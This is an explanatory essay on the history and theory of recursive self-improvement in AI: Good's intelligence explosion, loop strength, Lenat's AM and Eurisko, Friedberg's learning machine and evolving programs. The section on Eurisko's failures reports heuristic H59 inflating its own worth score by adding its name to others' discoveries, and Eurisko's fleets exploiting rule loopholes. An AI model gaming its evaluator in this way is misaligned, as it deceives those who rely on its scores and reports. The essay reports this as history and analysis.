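# Why AI systems that improve themselves have stalled: human designers, intrinsic difficulty or the limits of search

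## What counts as a system improving its successor

In artificial intelligence, self-improvement means that a system changes itself, or builds a successor, so that it performs better on some measure. The best-known argument about where this could lead is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the statistician I. J. Good. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people would need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

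Good had already sketched a route in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). Engineers would first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard and then, at many times the expense, one with that of a baby. They would educate the second machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. He guessed that this would happen in 1978. He thought machine intelligence might have a ceiling but more likely had none.

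Researchers wanted such programs before Good wrote. The 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth summer workshop listed self-improvement among seven aspects of AI to study. *Self-improving AI* (Hall, 2007) reviews fifty years of attempts and describes programs that learned for a while and then stalled at a low level. Programs that learned from experience did so only within an area fixed in advance, and the general-purpose ones "learned" only when somebody programmed them. Even Eurisko, Douglas Lenat's program that could revise its own rules of thumb, stopped improving.

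Many in the field concluded from this that it is a mistake to believe in a machine that improves itself without limit, and they called the mistake the "bootstrap fallacy". They were plainly right about the programs people had built, but the conclusion is much weaker as a claim about all possible machines, and Hall disagreed with it. Evolution also searches, builds a structure, and then faces the larger space of possibilities that the structure opens up. If that were enough to halt a process, he argued, evolution should have halted at single-celled life. Science has also kept going for centuries, although every scientist has limits. Neither analogy shows how to build such a machine, but both suggest that the programs stopped improving for some more specific reason than that unlimited self-improvement is impossible.

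### Three things that share a name

Suppose a chess program scores positions by adding up twelve weighted features, such as the number of knights and the safety of the king. A second program, the tuner, changes one weight slightly, plays 200 games between the new setting and the old one, and keeps the change if the new setting wins more often. After some weeks the player has become better at its task, playing chess, but the tuner works exactly as it did on the first day.

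A third program could adjust how far the tuner nudges a weight, how many games it plays per trial, and which weight it tries first. The tuner would then find good weights in fewer games, so the learning method would have improved. But the third program would not have changed, so it would be no better at adjusting tuners than before.

In the last case, the third program also works on its own code. When it finds a change that makes it better at finding changes, it uses that change in its next search. Only this case is recursive self-improvement, because the improver, the part that proposes changes, also improves.

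A stronger chess player is no help in redesigning a tuner, because playing chess and writing tuning rules are different skills. Good's argument avoids this gap because his machine surpasses people at everything, including machine design. In real programs, getting better at a task doesn't guarantee getting better at design. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that the loop can run through a research system of AI agents, people, automated tests and computers, rather than a single program that rewrites itself, provided that one cycle's improvements add to the capacity for the next.

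Writers still use "recursive self-improvement" loosely. Two researchers at METR, an organisation that measures what advanced AI models can do, sorted the term's current meanings in a note (METR, 2026). Some people apply it to any feedback from AI capabilities to AI development, some only to feedback strong enough for faster-than-exponential growth, and some only to development that runs without people. The two researchers stopped using it as a technical term and instead asked how strong the feedback is. One of them, Cunningham (2026), had already traced the vocabulary from Good onward in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* and found that writers coined most of the terms once and never used them again.

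### The parts of the loop and who supplies them

Every self-improvement loop has four parts. The representation is the language used to describe what the system can change. The improver proposes changes, and the evaluator is the test or score used to decide which ones to keep. Compute is the computing power that runs the loop. A program can look autonomous even when people supply most of these parts.

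In the chess example, the programmer chose the representation by choosing the twelve features. This fixed the search space, the set of all candidates the system could in principle propose. If none of the twelve features describes pawn structure, the tuner will never learn to take it into account, however long it runs. Widening the representation would slow learning. In Hall's version of the standard argument, every learning system needs some bias about where to look, and a stronger bias makes learning faster but also narrower and more likely to get stuck.

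The psychiatrist and cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby did not think the intelligence had to lie in the improver. *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier* (Ashby, 1956) argues that generating ideas is trivial, since a noisy vacuum tube will produce them in profusion, and that the hard part is selecting among them. Ashby then answered the old objection that a machine can select only what its designer made it select, and so can do no more than the designer. He replied that selection can happen in two stages. In his example, a man who needs a plumber chooses Green from two names, a selection of one bit. That choice leads his secretary to find Green's number among 50,000 in the directory, a much larger selection of 15.6 bits.

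Ashby's homeostat, an electrical device that searched for stable settings of its own circuits, worked on this principle. Ashby gave it about 300,000 random combinations and left it to find the ones that restored stability. The reply answers the objection as stated, because a machine can select better than its designer, but it does not show that the machine can design better than he can. Ashby still chose what counted as stable and where the combinations came from, and the homeostat could change neither.

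Even in chess, where the rules determine who won, winning is an imperfect evaluator, because a program can win without being the stronger player. Good observed that a machine with a stored opening trap might sometimes beat a grandmaster, which he called a hollow victory. He proposed shuffling the pieces on the back rank before each game, which gives 1,440 starting positions and removes the benefit of memorised openings. This repair to the evaluator came from a person, and such repairs are harder outside games. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and found that the evaluator was the bottleneck in every category of self-improvement it examined. In nearly all of this work, the system improves against a fixed outside standard and a person audits the outcome.

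Even in the most autonomous case in their survey, people specified the objective and the search space. The system, A-Evolve-Training, then ran four rounds of further training on a 30-billion-parameter language model, with no human involvement while it ran. It chose the data and recipe changes, launched the runs and decided what to keep.

Compute grows fastest from one level to the next. Testing a new weight takes 200 games. Testing a new tuning rule requires a whole tuning session under that rule, which takes 100,000 games if the session tries 500 weights. Testing a change to the improver requires letting the changed improver search for tuning rules, which takes five million games if it tries 50 of them.

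### Loop strength

How far a self-improvement loop goes depends on its loop strength, k, which is one round's gain divided by the previous round's gain. Suppose the first round raises the chess player's rating by 10 points and k stays the same from then on.

| k | Gains in the first four rounds | Total after ten rounds | Total in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25 | 20 | 20 |
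| 0.9 | 10, 9, 8.1, 7.3 | 65 | 100 |
| 1 | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 100 | no limit |
| 1.2 | 10, 12, 14.4, 17.3 | 260 | no limit |

The total after n rounds is 10 × (1 − kⁿ) / (1 − k) whenever k differs from 1. If k is below 1, kⁿ shrinks towards zero and the total approaches 10 / (1 − k). With k = 0.5, that limit is 20 points, and the player has 19.4 of them after five rounds. There may be far better settings within the search space, and the program may still be finding small improvements, but its gains shrink too fast to add up to more than 20. A k below 1 is therefore enough to stall the program, even if nothing blocks further improvement.

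A system that can improve its own improver speeds up only if k is above 1, because it can get better in every round and still gain less each time. *Recursive Self-Improvement*, an entry on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, skips this condition. It says that ordinary self-improvement gives linear gains, while improving the ability to improve makes each step yield exponentially more than the last. *Lossy self-improvement* (Lambert, 2026) lists three requirements for an explosion: AI must keep improving AI, each generation must bring a bigger gain than the one before (k is above 1), and friction must not wear the process down (k stays above 1). Lambert, who trains language models himself, expects friction to keep progress closer to linear.

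Early results are a poor guide to whether a loop's k is above or below 1. The second round brings 9 points with k = 0.9 and 11 with k = 1.1, and a 200-game match is too short to detect a difference of two rating points. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), which models AI research with a similar threshold, concludes that a system can become self-amplifying before anyone sees an acceleration.

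The same paper warns that fast progress can occur without any amplification. Suppose the chess program's owners add 10 points in every round by hand, with better features or more computers, while k is only 0.5. The gains per round climb from 10 to 15 to 17.5 and settle near 20. By then the program seems to be improving steadily, and about half of each gain comes from the loop. If the owners then stop adding points, the next rounds bring about 10, 5 and 2.5 points, and the program stalls.

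The value of k depends partly on how performance is measured. If the score is the percentage of chess puzzles solved, gains have to shrink near 100, and k falls below 1 whatever the program is doing. A program can also appear to stall because its rounds take longer. If k is 1.2 but each round lasts twice as long as the one before, the gain per month falls by 40 per cent from round to round. Conversely, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that growth towards a vertical line, the most dramatic version of Good's explosion, is possible only if the time per round shrinks rapidly towards zero.

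Economists have applied this reasoning to AI research as a whole. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the elasticities around the loop, where an elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1 per cent change in another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that making AI 1 per cent better speeds up research by 0.8 per cent, and that making research 1 per cent faster improves AI by 0.5 per cent. A 1 per cent improvement in AI then leads to a further improvement of 0.4 per cent. The paper's rough calculation is that present feedback is too weak to sustain an acceleration, but is rising. METR's note, by two of the paper's authors, describes the estimates behind this as very loose and names the effect of better models on the rate of algorithmic progress as the most uncertain link.

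### Three explanations of the stall

There are three main explanations for why k was below 1, and they predict different outcomes if a capable machine takes over the work that people did.

1. People supplied the parts that mattered. The early gains came out of representations, starting rules and evaluators that human designers had built, and the programs stopped once they had used these up. On this view a machine as good as the designers would supply new parts itself, and improvement would resume and continue without people.

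2. Each further improvement is harder to find. Any searcher, human or machine, takes the easy gains first and then gets less for the same effort. A capable machine would bring a burst of progress because it works faster and more cheaply than people, and the burst would fade unless its research ability grew faster than the difficulty.

3. Searching for and testing improvements costs too much. Good changes exist within the search space, but the program has to try too many candidates, or pay too much for each trial, to reach them. Replacing people would then help only as far as the machine guessed better or tested more cheaply, and otherwise progress would follow the supply of compute.

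These can all be true of one program, and they can be hard to tell apart because part of a good designer's skill is knowing what not to try. If the chess programmer suggests a thirteenth feature and the player improves at once, he has supplied a missing part of the representation. He has also saved the program a search through thousands of useless features, and so raised its hit rate, the share of proposed candidates that turn out to be useful. Whether a program with a wider representation could have found the same feature alone depends on how many candidates it would have had to test and how much computation each test would take.

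## AM and Eurisko: what they found and where they stopped

AM, a program that Douglas Lenat wrote for his doctorate at Stanford University, created mathematical concepts by combining and altering the ones it already had. Lenat reported in *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics* that it rediscovered hundreds of familiar concepts in one hour. Its hit rate was high at first, but later few of its alterations led to useful concepts. Lenat spent the next six years on a successor, Eurisko, which applied the same method to its own heuristics, the rules of thumb that guided its search. Because these rules produced the program's improvements, Eurisko was an attempt at recursive self-improvement in the strict sense.

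### How AM worked

Lenat's thesis, *AM* (1976), describes a program that started with 115 simple concepts from set theory, such as equality and union, and about 250 heuristics. He gave it no numbers and no method of proof. Each concept was a record with 25 slots, including its definition, its examples, its generalisations and a score for its worth. Most slots started blank, and all AM did was choose a slot and try to fill it. This produced new concepts, each of which added dozens more blank slots.

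AM chose what to do next from an agenda, a list of tasks with reasons for doing each one. It took the task with the best reasons, ran the heuristics that applied to it, and added any new tasks they suggested to the list. Under one heuristic, if ten times as many objects failed a test as passed it, a weaker test might be more interesting. When AM looked for pairs of equal sets, it found so few that it weakened equality. One result was the test "has the same length as", which is a step towards the idea of number.

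AM went on to natural numbers, multiplication, factors and prime numbers, and it conjectured that every number has a unique factorisation into primes. Lenat reported that AM found no mathematics on its own that was new to the world, though people who followed up its suggestions produced a couple of new results. He also added a couple of dozen concepts from plane geometry and judged AM almost as productive there, so its heuristics were not limited to set theory.

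### Small edits to short definitions

AM did not operate on mathematical ideas directly. A concept's definition was a short piece of code in Lisp, the programming language Lenat used, and running the code on an object told AM whether the object was an example of the concept. Looking back on both programs in *EURISKO* (1983), Lenat gives the definition of a set of sets:

```
(lambda (s) (AND (Apply* (Defn Set) s)
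                 (EVERY s (Defn Set))))
```

The code takes an object s and checks that s is a set and that every element of s is also a set. To generalise the concept, AM could replace "Set" with "List" in both places, which gives a test for a list of lists. AM treated the new code as the definition of a related concept, created a record for it, and might later look for examples and for conjectures about them. The edit required no knowledge of what a list is, but the result was usually meaningful.

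Lenat came to think that this success was close to a fluke. Lisp has deep roots in mathematics, so common mathematical ideas are short in Lisp, and a small change to a short definition often gives another idea that mathematicians care about. Short expressions are also easier to find. A vocabulary of 20 words allows 8,000 expressions of three words and about ten trillion of ten words, so a program that edits almost blindly has a fair chance of finding a useful three-word expression but almost no chance of finding a useful ten-word one.

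AM built new concepts from old ones, so its definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page. Its editing operations stayed the same, and its hit rate fell because a single change to half a page of code seldom produced a new idea.

Lenat listed four possible remedies. AM could acquire new editing operations, though he thought these would rarely turn up. It could acquire new heuristics suited to the fields it had opened up, such as number theory. Its programming vocabulary could change so that long definitions became short again. Finally, a human expert could work alongside it. Lenat set out to get new heuristics in 1976 and did not consider changing the vocabulary until 1979, but in 1983 he thought the new vocabulary and the expert were the most powerful of the four.

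### Heuristics that edit heuristics

Heuristics were Lisp code too, so Lenat let AM's heuristics operate on one another. "Time after time, the results were terrible," he wrote. Most of the new rules were useless, and many were harmful. A heuristic then had an IF part with the conditions for using it and a THEN part with the actions to take. Many of these parts were over a page long, longer than the definitions AM had already failed on. Lisp was naturally suited to mathematics but not to heuristics, so it could not make up for the length.

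Fixing this took from 1976 to 1982, and people did most of the work. Lenat and his colleagues, including Russ Greiner and Greg Harris, who helped build the language underneath Eurisko, split the rules' long IF and THEN parts into many small slots. They looked for code that several rules shared. For instance, many rules printed something at the end, so they created a slot called ThenFinallyPrint and moved the print commands into it. The commands became shorter because the slot supplied the details they had in common. The researchers repeated this for other types of test and action until no general IF or THEN part remained. The average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3, and the old editing operations began to produce a high share of useful rules again.

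Small slots also made edits safer. Every entry in the slot ThenDefineNewConcepts creates new records, follows a standard format and takes about ten seconds per record, so Eurisko could alter an entry and usually get something that ran and made sense. A page of undivided code gave Eurisko no such guide to each line's purpose.

Eurisko eventually did some of this splitting itself. When it was designing computer chips, its Parts slot filled with dozens and sometimes hundreds of entries. Eurisko had one heuristic for splitting any slot with about three times the average number of entries, and another for finding ways to divide them. It replaced Parts with separate slots for gates, wires and other components. On average, a new kind of slot appeared for every seven heuristics that Eurisko found. But Lenat says that Eurisko rarely did this, and the splitting built on years of human work, which matters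 for the argument that human designers were the limit.

Eurisko stored each heuristic as a concept like any other, so a heuristic could operate on ships, numbers or other heuristics without special machinery. But testing heuristics was slow, as was testing tuning rules in the chess example. Lenat estimated that testing a heuristic takes about ten times as much effort as testing an ordinary concept.

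### How Eurisko revised H12

Eurisko's handling of a heuristic called H12 shows the process from start to finish. Eurisko had used H12 many times. Under another heuristic, any operator that had often been successful was worth trying to generalise. A heuristic counts as a kind of operator, so Eurisko put the task of generalising H12 on an agenda and later carried it out.

H12 had a slot called If-Potentially-Relevant, which held several conditions joined by AND as a quick first check on whether the rule might apply. One of the editing heuristics changed AND to OR, so that meeting any one condition was enough. The new version passed the quick check much more often, but it passed the full check that followed no more often than the original, and the quick check took about as long to run as before. The edit gained nothing, and Eurisko deleted the new rule.

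Eurisko then wrote several heuristics, each of which would have prevented the mistake. One banned replacing AND with OR in the conditions of a heuristic, another banned generalising the quick check, and a third banned changing the main connective in any slot. Most were bound to be too sweeping, since they all came from a single failure, so Eurisko gave each only some chance of being followed and recorded how it performed. It permanently kept the ban on replacing AND with OR and a variant of the ban on generalising the quick check.

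This improved Eurisko's ability to improve itself, since it would waste less time when it next edited a heuristic. But the surviving rules were prohibitions, so they could raise the hit rate by removing bad candidates and gave Eurisko no new kind of edit to try. Lenat did not measure how much such rules helped from one round to the next, so we can't tell from this episode whether k was above 1.

### What Eurisko found

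Lenat first tried Eurisko on the mathematics AM had started with. He and the computer scientists Woody Bledsoe and Herbert Simon condensed most of AM's 243 heuristics into fifty more general ones. After about 500 hours, Eurisko had evaluated a thousand new concepts and rated 200 of them interesting, a judgement that people later confirmed. Eleven of the 200 were valuable new heuristics and seven were useful new kinds of slot. One of the heuristics was that if a program will use an inverse function even once, it is usually worth looking for a fast way to compute it. Eurisko derived this from working with multiplication, which is quick, and factorisation, which is slow.

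Eurisko found no powerful heuristics specific to set theory or number theory. Lenat suggested that mathematicians had left few easy discoveries in such an old field, or that the traditional way he had organised Eurisko's mathematical knowledge was too rigid. Both explanations fit the results, since its hit rate of one in five was high but most of its finds were already familiar.

#### The fleet game

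Eurisko's best-known success was in Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron, a war game in which players design fleets of spaceships and then fight with them. Each player has a trillion credits to spend, and more than a hundred pages of rules set out the costs and restrictions. The battles are mostly simple, so the better design usually wins. Each ship has about 50 parameters with around ten possible values each, and a fleet can include up to 100 different ships, so nobody could check every possible fleet.

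Lenat added 146 concepts about the game by hand and supplied a starting fleet of twenty large ships, each with moderate armour and one huge gun. Eurisko altered the design, ran a simulated battle against the previous fleet and compared the two. It wrote rules that might explain why one side had won, tested them on records of earlier battles, and designed further fleets to choose between the remaining rules. Its alterations were random at first. Later these rules guided them, though some useful designs still came from accidents. The only survivor of one awful fleet was a tiny lifeboat that the enemy could not hit, so Eurisko made such a ship a standard part of its fleets.

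By the end, Eurisko's fleet had 96 ships, mostly slow and heavily armoured, with large numbers of small missile weapons. Most human players brought about 20 large ships with huge guns. The game's designers believed this design was near the optimum after modelling it on a computer. In a typical battle, after four exchanges of fire, such an opponent had one ship left and Eurisko had 46.

Eurisko's fleet won the national tournament in 1981. The organisers changed the rules to remove most of its advantages, and Eurisko designed another fleet, this time mostly of very fast ships without armour, which won in 1982. Many of its specific design rules had become useless, but it could still use the general rule that the best choice was usually close to the extreme but not at it. The second victory is better evidence of learning than the first, because Eurisko could use what it had found under one set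 of rules to search faster under another.

Eurisko's fleets exploited loopholes in the rules. For example, a hit on the crew reduced its number to the next lower power of ten, so Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit left 100, which was still enough. Eurisko won the game with these discoveries, but they had little to do with real naval warfare. In *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search* (1983), Lenat describes the same limit in other fields. He writes that a program that experiments in a simulation of Newton's physics can rediscover Newton's laws but will never discover relativity.

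Eurisko used 1,300 hours of computing time on the game. About every 12 hours, Lenat went through its output, removed rules he considered wrong and rewarded those he liked. He credited himself with 60 per cent of the victory and Eurisko with 40 per cent, and thought neither could have won alone. He expected a purely random search to fail, but he did not report a run without heuristics that used the same computing time, so the victories do not show how much the heuristics contributed.

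Eurisko also stopped making progress in the fleet game. In one run, it gave the game a separate agenda of tasks. This agenda got shorter as Eurisko used up its ideas, and after some days the program merged the remaining tasks back into its agenda for games in general.

#### Chips and simulated evolution

In chip design, Eurisko looked for devices that could form three-dimensional circuits. It combined regions of different materials, worked out how the device would behave, compared that behavior with functions it had on record and scored the result. At first it worked at the level of individual charge carriers moving through the material. It soon reinvented well-known components, including a standard type of transistor, because these were short expressions in the language the researchers had defined.

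James Gibbons, the Stanford professor serving as the project's expert, decided that this level was too low, and the team moved to the paths along which current flows. Heuristics about symmetry then quickly led to a simple device that computes two logical functions, NAND and OR, at once. The researchers later used it as a building block in their designs.

In chip design, about one plausible candidate in 500 turned out to be interesting, and the search took roughly ten times as long as the one for fleets. Lenat thought the task would have been beyond the computers of the 1980s if the rate had been one in a billion, and would not have needed an AI program if it had been one in five. The hit rate was about a hundred times lower than in mathematics, although the finds were more valuable because the field was new. The two rates are only loosely comparable, since "interesting" meant something different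 in each field.

The clearest comparison of search with and without heuristics came from simulated evolution, in which artificial animals competed and the fittest produced mutated offspring. With random mutation, the population hardly progressed. Eurisko then learned rules from the animals that did well. These rules made a mutation in one trait more likely to alter another if the two had changed together before. For example, an animal that became weaker in combat might also become more alert to nearby predators.

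With these rules, a single generation could produce an animal with thicker, whiter fur, more fat and smaller ears, and evolution became quite rapid. This supports the view that random search wastes most of its trials and that a program can learn to waste fewer. But Lenat's 1983 account gives no figures for the speed of either version, so we cannot tell how large the benefit was or whether it kept growing.

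### Failures of self-modification

One of the first heuristics that Eurisko created, H59, soon had a worth of 999 out of 1,000. Lenat was excited, but when he examined the rule he could not see why it scored so highly. He watched it run and found that whenever Eurisko made a valuable new conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers, so it received credit for work that other rules had done.

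Problems of this kind were hard to prevent because the rules could alter any of Eurisko's code, including any safeguard. The evaluator was part of the search space, so a rule that changed the scores could do as well as one that made discoveries. Lenat finally protected a small amount of code from changes by the rest of the system, which also prevented Eurisko from improving that code.

On another occasion, an experiment by Eurisko led to a heuristic for deleting all machine-made heuristics because they were terrible. That heuristic was itself machine-made, and by luck it was among the first that Eurisko deleted.

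To let Eurisko improve the way it worked, Lenat had also stored its control code, which chose topics, tasks and rules, in a form it could edit. Its edits to this code always caused bugs, which he blamed on its poor grasp of programming and of how learning works. The format did let Eurisko explain what it was doing and detect when it might be stuck in an infinite loop.

Edits to less central code went a little better. Eurisko found that EQ, one of Lisp's tests for equality, was a narrower version of another, EQUAL. It tried putting the narrower test first, and EQUAL became faster, which exposed a small bug in that version of Lisp. It also swapped the tests throughout its own code. Most of the swaps did nothing useful or broke something, but a few were improvements. Lenat, who had written the code with some care, concluded that a random change to a large program with thousands of interdependent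 parts will probably cause an error. Eurisko's programming successes all came where people had already broken the code into small units.

### Disputes about why the programs worked

The computer scientist Tom Dietterich pointed out in *Lenat's AM program* (1987) that Lenat's explanation of AM's success and stall changed over time. In his thesis, Lenat credited the heuristics and blamed the stall on AM's inability to create new ones. Eight years later, he and John Seely Brown emphasised the representation instead. In 1987 he and Edward Feigenbaum wrote that the ultimate limit was a lack of everyday knowledge, not computing time or the need for new representations. On this view, a discovery program would need to start with a large share of what people know about the world.

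*Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, by Lenat and Brown, gives the explanation that draws most directly on the programs' behaviour. It depends on how closely a concept's form, the code the program operates on, matches its content. The two matched in AM's early definitions, so a small change to the code usually made a small, sensible change to the meaning. The match worsened as the definitions grew, and for heuristics it hardly existed until Lenat and his colleagues engineered it. This explains why the same editing operations worked on short mathematical definitions, failed on page-long rules and worked again on short slots. But the rules and tasks also changed during those six years, so the improvement was not a controlled test of the representation.

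Dietterich complained that nobody had rigorously tested any of Lenat's explanations. He suggested instead that AM's operations for creating concepts produced a space so dense in interesting mathematics that almost any search would have succeeded. If so, trying everything would have taken only moderately more computation than following the heuristics, and neither the Lisp definitions nor everyday knowledge mattered much.

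He had some evidence for this. Weimin Shen, a student at Carnegie Mellon University, had written a set of operators that rediscovered many of AM's concepts by brute force, including addition, multiplication, square roots and logarithms. Shen's program didn't operate on the concepts' internal code. His results make AM's early discoveries look less impressive and weaken the claim that they depended on Lisp. They are weaker evidence about the stall, because Shen already knew which concepts AM had found when he chose his operators, and a search space can contain many discoveries near the starting point and few further out.

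The matter was hard to settle from Lenat's descriptions. In *AM* (1984), Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna used the program as an example of a wider problem in AI research. Researchers built large programs that looked impressive but didn't clearly state what theory the programs embodied, so others had no stable base to build on. Ritchie and Hanna thought AM's performance was impressive but its techniques were obscure.

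Even AM's discovery of prime numbers has more than one explanation. Lenat's thesis attributes it to a heuristic for examining extreme cases, which led AM to look at the numbers with the fewest divisors. *Discovery Systems* (Haase, 1987) attributes it to a different heuristic, which picked out factorisations into just two numbers. Unless readers know which heuristic led to a discovery, they cannot tell what would have happened without it.

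### Haase's Cyrano

Ken Haase, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tried to find out by building a successor called Cyrano. His first account of it, *Discovery Systems* (1986), called Lenat and Brown's explanation correct but incomplete. Haase argued that a discovery program needs more than a good starting representation because it keeps adding to its own vocabulary. It must also be able to use each new concept to make the next discovery, or it will get stuck.

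Once AM had defined prime numbers, a general heuristic for restricting operations could apply addition to primes alone. The sums appeared to cover the even numbers, which led AM to Goldbach's conjecture that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes.

CANONIZE, the heuristic that had led AM to numbers, did not meet the condition. AM had one test for whether two lists were equal and a weaker one for whether they had the same size. CANONIZE looked for a way to transform the lists so that any two of the same size would become equal, and it did this by replacing every element with the symbol T. Any list of three objects then became T, T, T, which can stand for the number three. Lenat named these lists "Numbers", and they became the basis of AM's best work.

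AM used CANONIZE only once. Haase showed that the heuristic could recognise only a few simple changes to lists, such as adding or reordering elements, and that the collections of Ts it produced no longer had any structure of this kind. AM had also never recorded that it had sorted all lists into classes by size. Lenat supplied that meaning himself when he chose the name. So the length of the definitions was only one cause of the stall. Another was that one of AM's most productive steps could not use its own output.

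Cyrano replaced CANONIZE with a method that creates the classes explicitly. The number five, for example, is the class of all lists with five elements. Cyrano carries the existing operations over from lists to these classes, so joining two lists becomes adding two numbers. Everything it creates is in the same format as its starting material. Haase expected that Cyrano could later apply the method to numbers as well and sort them into further classes, as in arithmetic with remainders.

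By 1986, Cyrano could construct numbers and some operations on them from set theory. But in 1987 it had still not advanced far enough for Haase to test his larger prediction, and he did not yet know how to choose among the many possible new classes. Cyrano could try classes on a random sample and reject some whose members overlapped too much, but Haase called his other ideas for choosing speculation. Making every output usable lets the search continue, but doesn't keep the amount of computation manageable. Haase expected performance to decline as the vocabulary grew, unless the program could also revise its own search methods, an ability Lenat had tried to give Eurisko.

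### The surviving code

For decades, outsiders could not check how the programs worked. Lenat kept Eurisko's source code largely to himself and later said that he no longer had a copy of either program. In November 2023, after Lenat's death, a programmer searched for file names from the thesis and found Lenat's old Stanford files in a public archive. *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, by White_Flame, describes the discovery. The files, which were password-protected while Lenat was alive, include code for AM, Eurisko and the fleet game.

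Another programmer then got Eurisko to run with almost no changes. *EURISKO*, by seveno4, provides the code and instructions for running it on Medley Interlisp, a revived version of the Lisp system that Lenat used. Stanford's library also has a printout of *AM coding in Interlisp* (Lenat, 1975), from shortly before the thesis. A group led by Bruce Porter had already rebuilt AM in Prolog, another programming language, and that code survives as the University of Texas at Austin's *am-utexas*.

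Researchers can now test some of the old explanations directly. They could remove AM's heuristics and count how many useful concepts it still finds, or run Eurisko for longer and measure whether the heuristics it creates raise the hit rate. Repeating the tournament victories would be harder, because the fleets came from 1,300 hours of computing in which Lenat regularly deleted and rewarded rules, and another person would make different choices.

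## Other early attempts: random mutation, evolving programs and proof search

Lenat started his programs with heuristics he had written by hand. Other researchers wanted a machine that began with much less. In the 1950s Richard Friedberg had a machine assemble programs at random and learn from its successes. Later researchers bred populations of programs, and sometimes bred the rules for mutating them as well. In the 1990s Jürgen Schmidhuber built learners that rewrote their own code and undid any change that failed to raise their reward. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, then replaced trial with proof, designing a machine that changes itself only once it has proved that the change will be useful.

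### Friedberg's learning machine

Friedberg was a medical student at Harvard when he ran his experiments on an IBM 704 computer in the summer of 1957. He simulated a very simple computer called Herman, along with a Teacher that checked Herman's answers and a Learner that altered Herman's program. Each program had 64 instructions. In one task, Herman had to compute the AND of two bits (1 if both are 1, otherwise 0) and put the answer in an assigned place.

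In Friedberg's machine, the Learner tried many programs and kept a score for each instruction. Friedberg described it as choosing, for each location in the program, the instruction that had most often accompanied a successful result. The Learner never changed, so the machine could get better at a task but could not improve how it learned.

The system solved some extremely simple problems, but slowly. *Some experiments in machine learning* (1959) reports that it made several hundred thousand errors before its first success. A task that combined two such problems would take several hundred thousand times as long, perhaps a million hours of computing, because a program would have to get both halves right at once.

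Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, pointed out in 1961 that the machine had taken about 1,000 times longer than expected from pure chance, which would mean drawing a completely new random program for every trial. Part of the reason was that the Learner changed one instruction at a time. Most small changes to a failing program produce another failing program, so the machine could spend a long time trying similar useless programs, while a fresh draw would have moved away from them at once.

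Minsky thought the deeper fault was in how the machine assigned credit. An instruction that fetches a bit is useful only if a later instruction uses that bit. The Learner scored the two instructions separately, although only the combination deserved credit.

In *A Learning Machine*, Friedberg, Dunham and North (1959) tried to improve the design. They compared machines with and without the scoring mechanism and concluded that grading individual instructions could help. Minsky disagreed. The new machine still did slightly worse than chance, even with some useful instructions supplied at the start, and he thought the changes had helped only by making the search more random. Both findings can be true, since scoring could improve a poor search and still leave it worse than a random one.

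The 1959 experiments had one clear success, from splitting a problem into parts and solving them in order. If each of two parts takes 300,000 random trials, solving them separately takes 600,000 trials and solving them together takes 90 billion. But the successful experiment did not use the scoring mechanism. Minsky concluded that a learning system could handle very hard problems only if it could build on earlier results, and that it would need a series of gradually harder problems. Otherwise it would need advanced abilities from the start, or exploration on the scale of biological evolution.

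Friedberg was modest about his results from the beginning. In The Harvard Crimson's *Friedberg Finds Computer Shows Ability to 'Learn'*, he said of the machine's success, "I am not satisfied by the way it came about." He thought he was as far from his goal as the first person to notice that paper sticks to a comb was from discovering radio.

### Programs that evolve their own operators

Genetic programming keeps a population of programs, tests them on a problem and breeds from the best. The usual operators for making new programs are mutation, which alters part of a program, and crossover, which exchanges parts between two programs. Crossover partly avoids Friedberg's problem of assigning credit because it can pass on a whole group of instructions that work together. But a person normally writes the operators, so the programs improve while the method of producing them stays the same.

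Schmidhuber proposed in 1987 that the operators should evolve too. In his meta-genetic programming, one population of programs works on the problem, and a second consists of operators, which are also programs. An operator does well if the programs it produces do well. A third population can supply operators for the second, and so on. If the operators could also improve one another, this would be recursive self-improvement.

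Good operators are hard to recognise because even a good one produces mostly bad offspring. Judging one so takes many test runs, and the computation required multiplies with each added population, as it did with each level above the chess tuner. Schmidhuber later grouped the method with Eurisko as one that judges changes by experience and does not necessarily favour the best ones.

The computer scientist Lee Spector eliminated the separate population of operators. In his autoconstructive evolution, every program contains the code that makes its own children, so a program must both solve the problem and reproduce well. Spector wrote his programs in Push, a language he designed so that almost any random sequence of instructions would run.

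A program that copies itself exactly passes on a good score without any risk, and once such copies fill the population, the search ends. Spector therefore banned exact copies, another fix to the loop that a person had to make. For years his systems could solve only simple problems, and ordinary genetic programming with hand-written operators did better. One likely reason is that selection acts quickly on how well a program solves the problem but only slowly on how well it reproduces, since the benefit of reproducing well appears in its descendants.

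The biologist Thomas Ray went further in Tierra, an artificial world he built around 1990, by not giving the programs a problem to solve. They competed for memory and processor time, and those that copied themselves most successfully became common. Ray started with a single program of 80 instructions that could copy itself, and added random mutations. Parasites of about 45 instructions soon appeared, which had no copying code and used their neighbours' instead. Later, programs evolved that could resist the parasites.

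Adami (1995), in *Learning and complexity in genetic auto-adaptive systems*, found that Tierra's programs adapted to their environment in sudden transitions, at a rate that depended on external settings such as the mutation rate and population size. This gives no sign that the population was getting better at evolving.

Novelty in Tierra and similar worlds levelled off after the early bursts. Programs became shorter and faster at copying, and new forms of parasitism appeared, but the programs did not keep developing new abilities as living things have. Ray's world may have been too simple to reward anything beyond efficient copying, in which case its human designer was the limit. The runs may also have been too small, since biological evolution had vastly more organisms and time, and the levelling-off alone is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

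### Self-modifying policies

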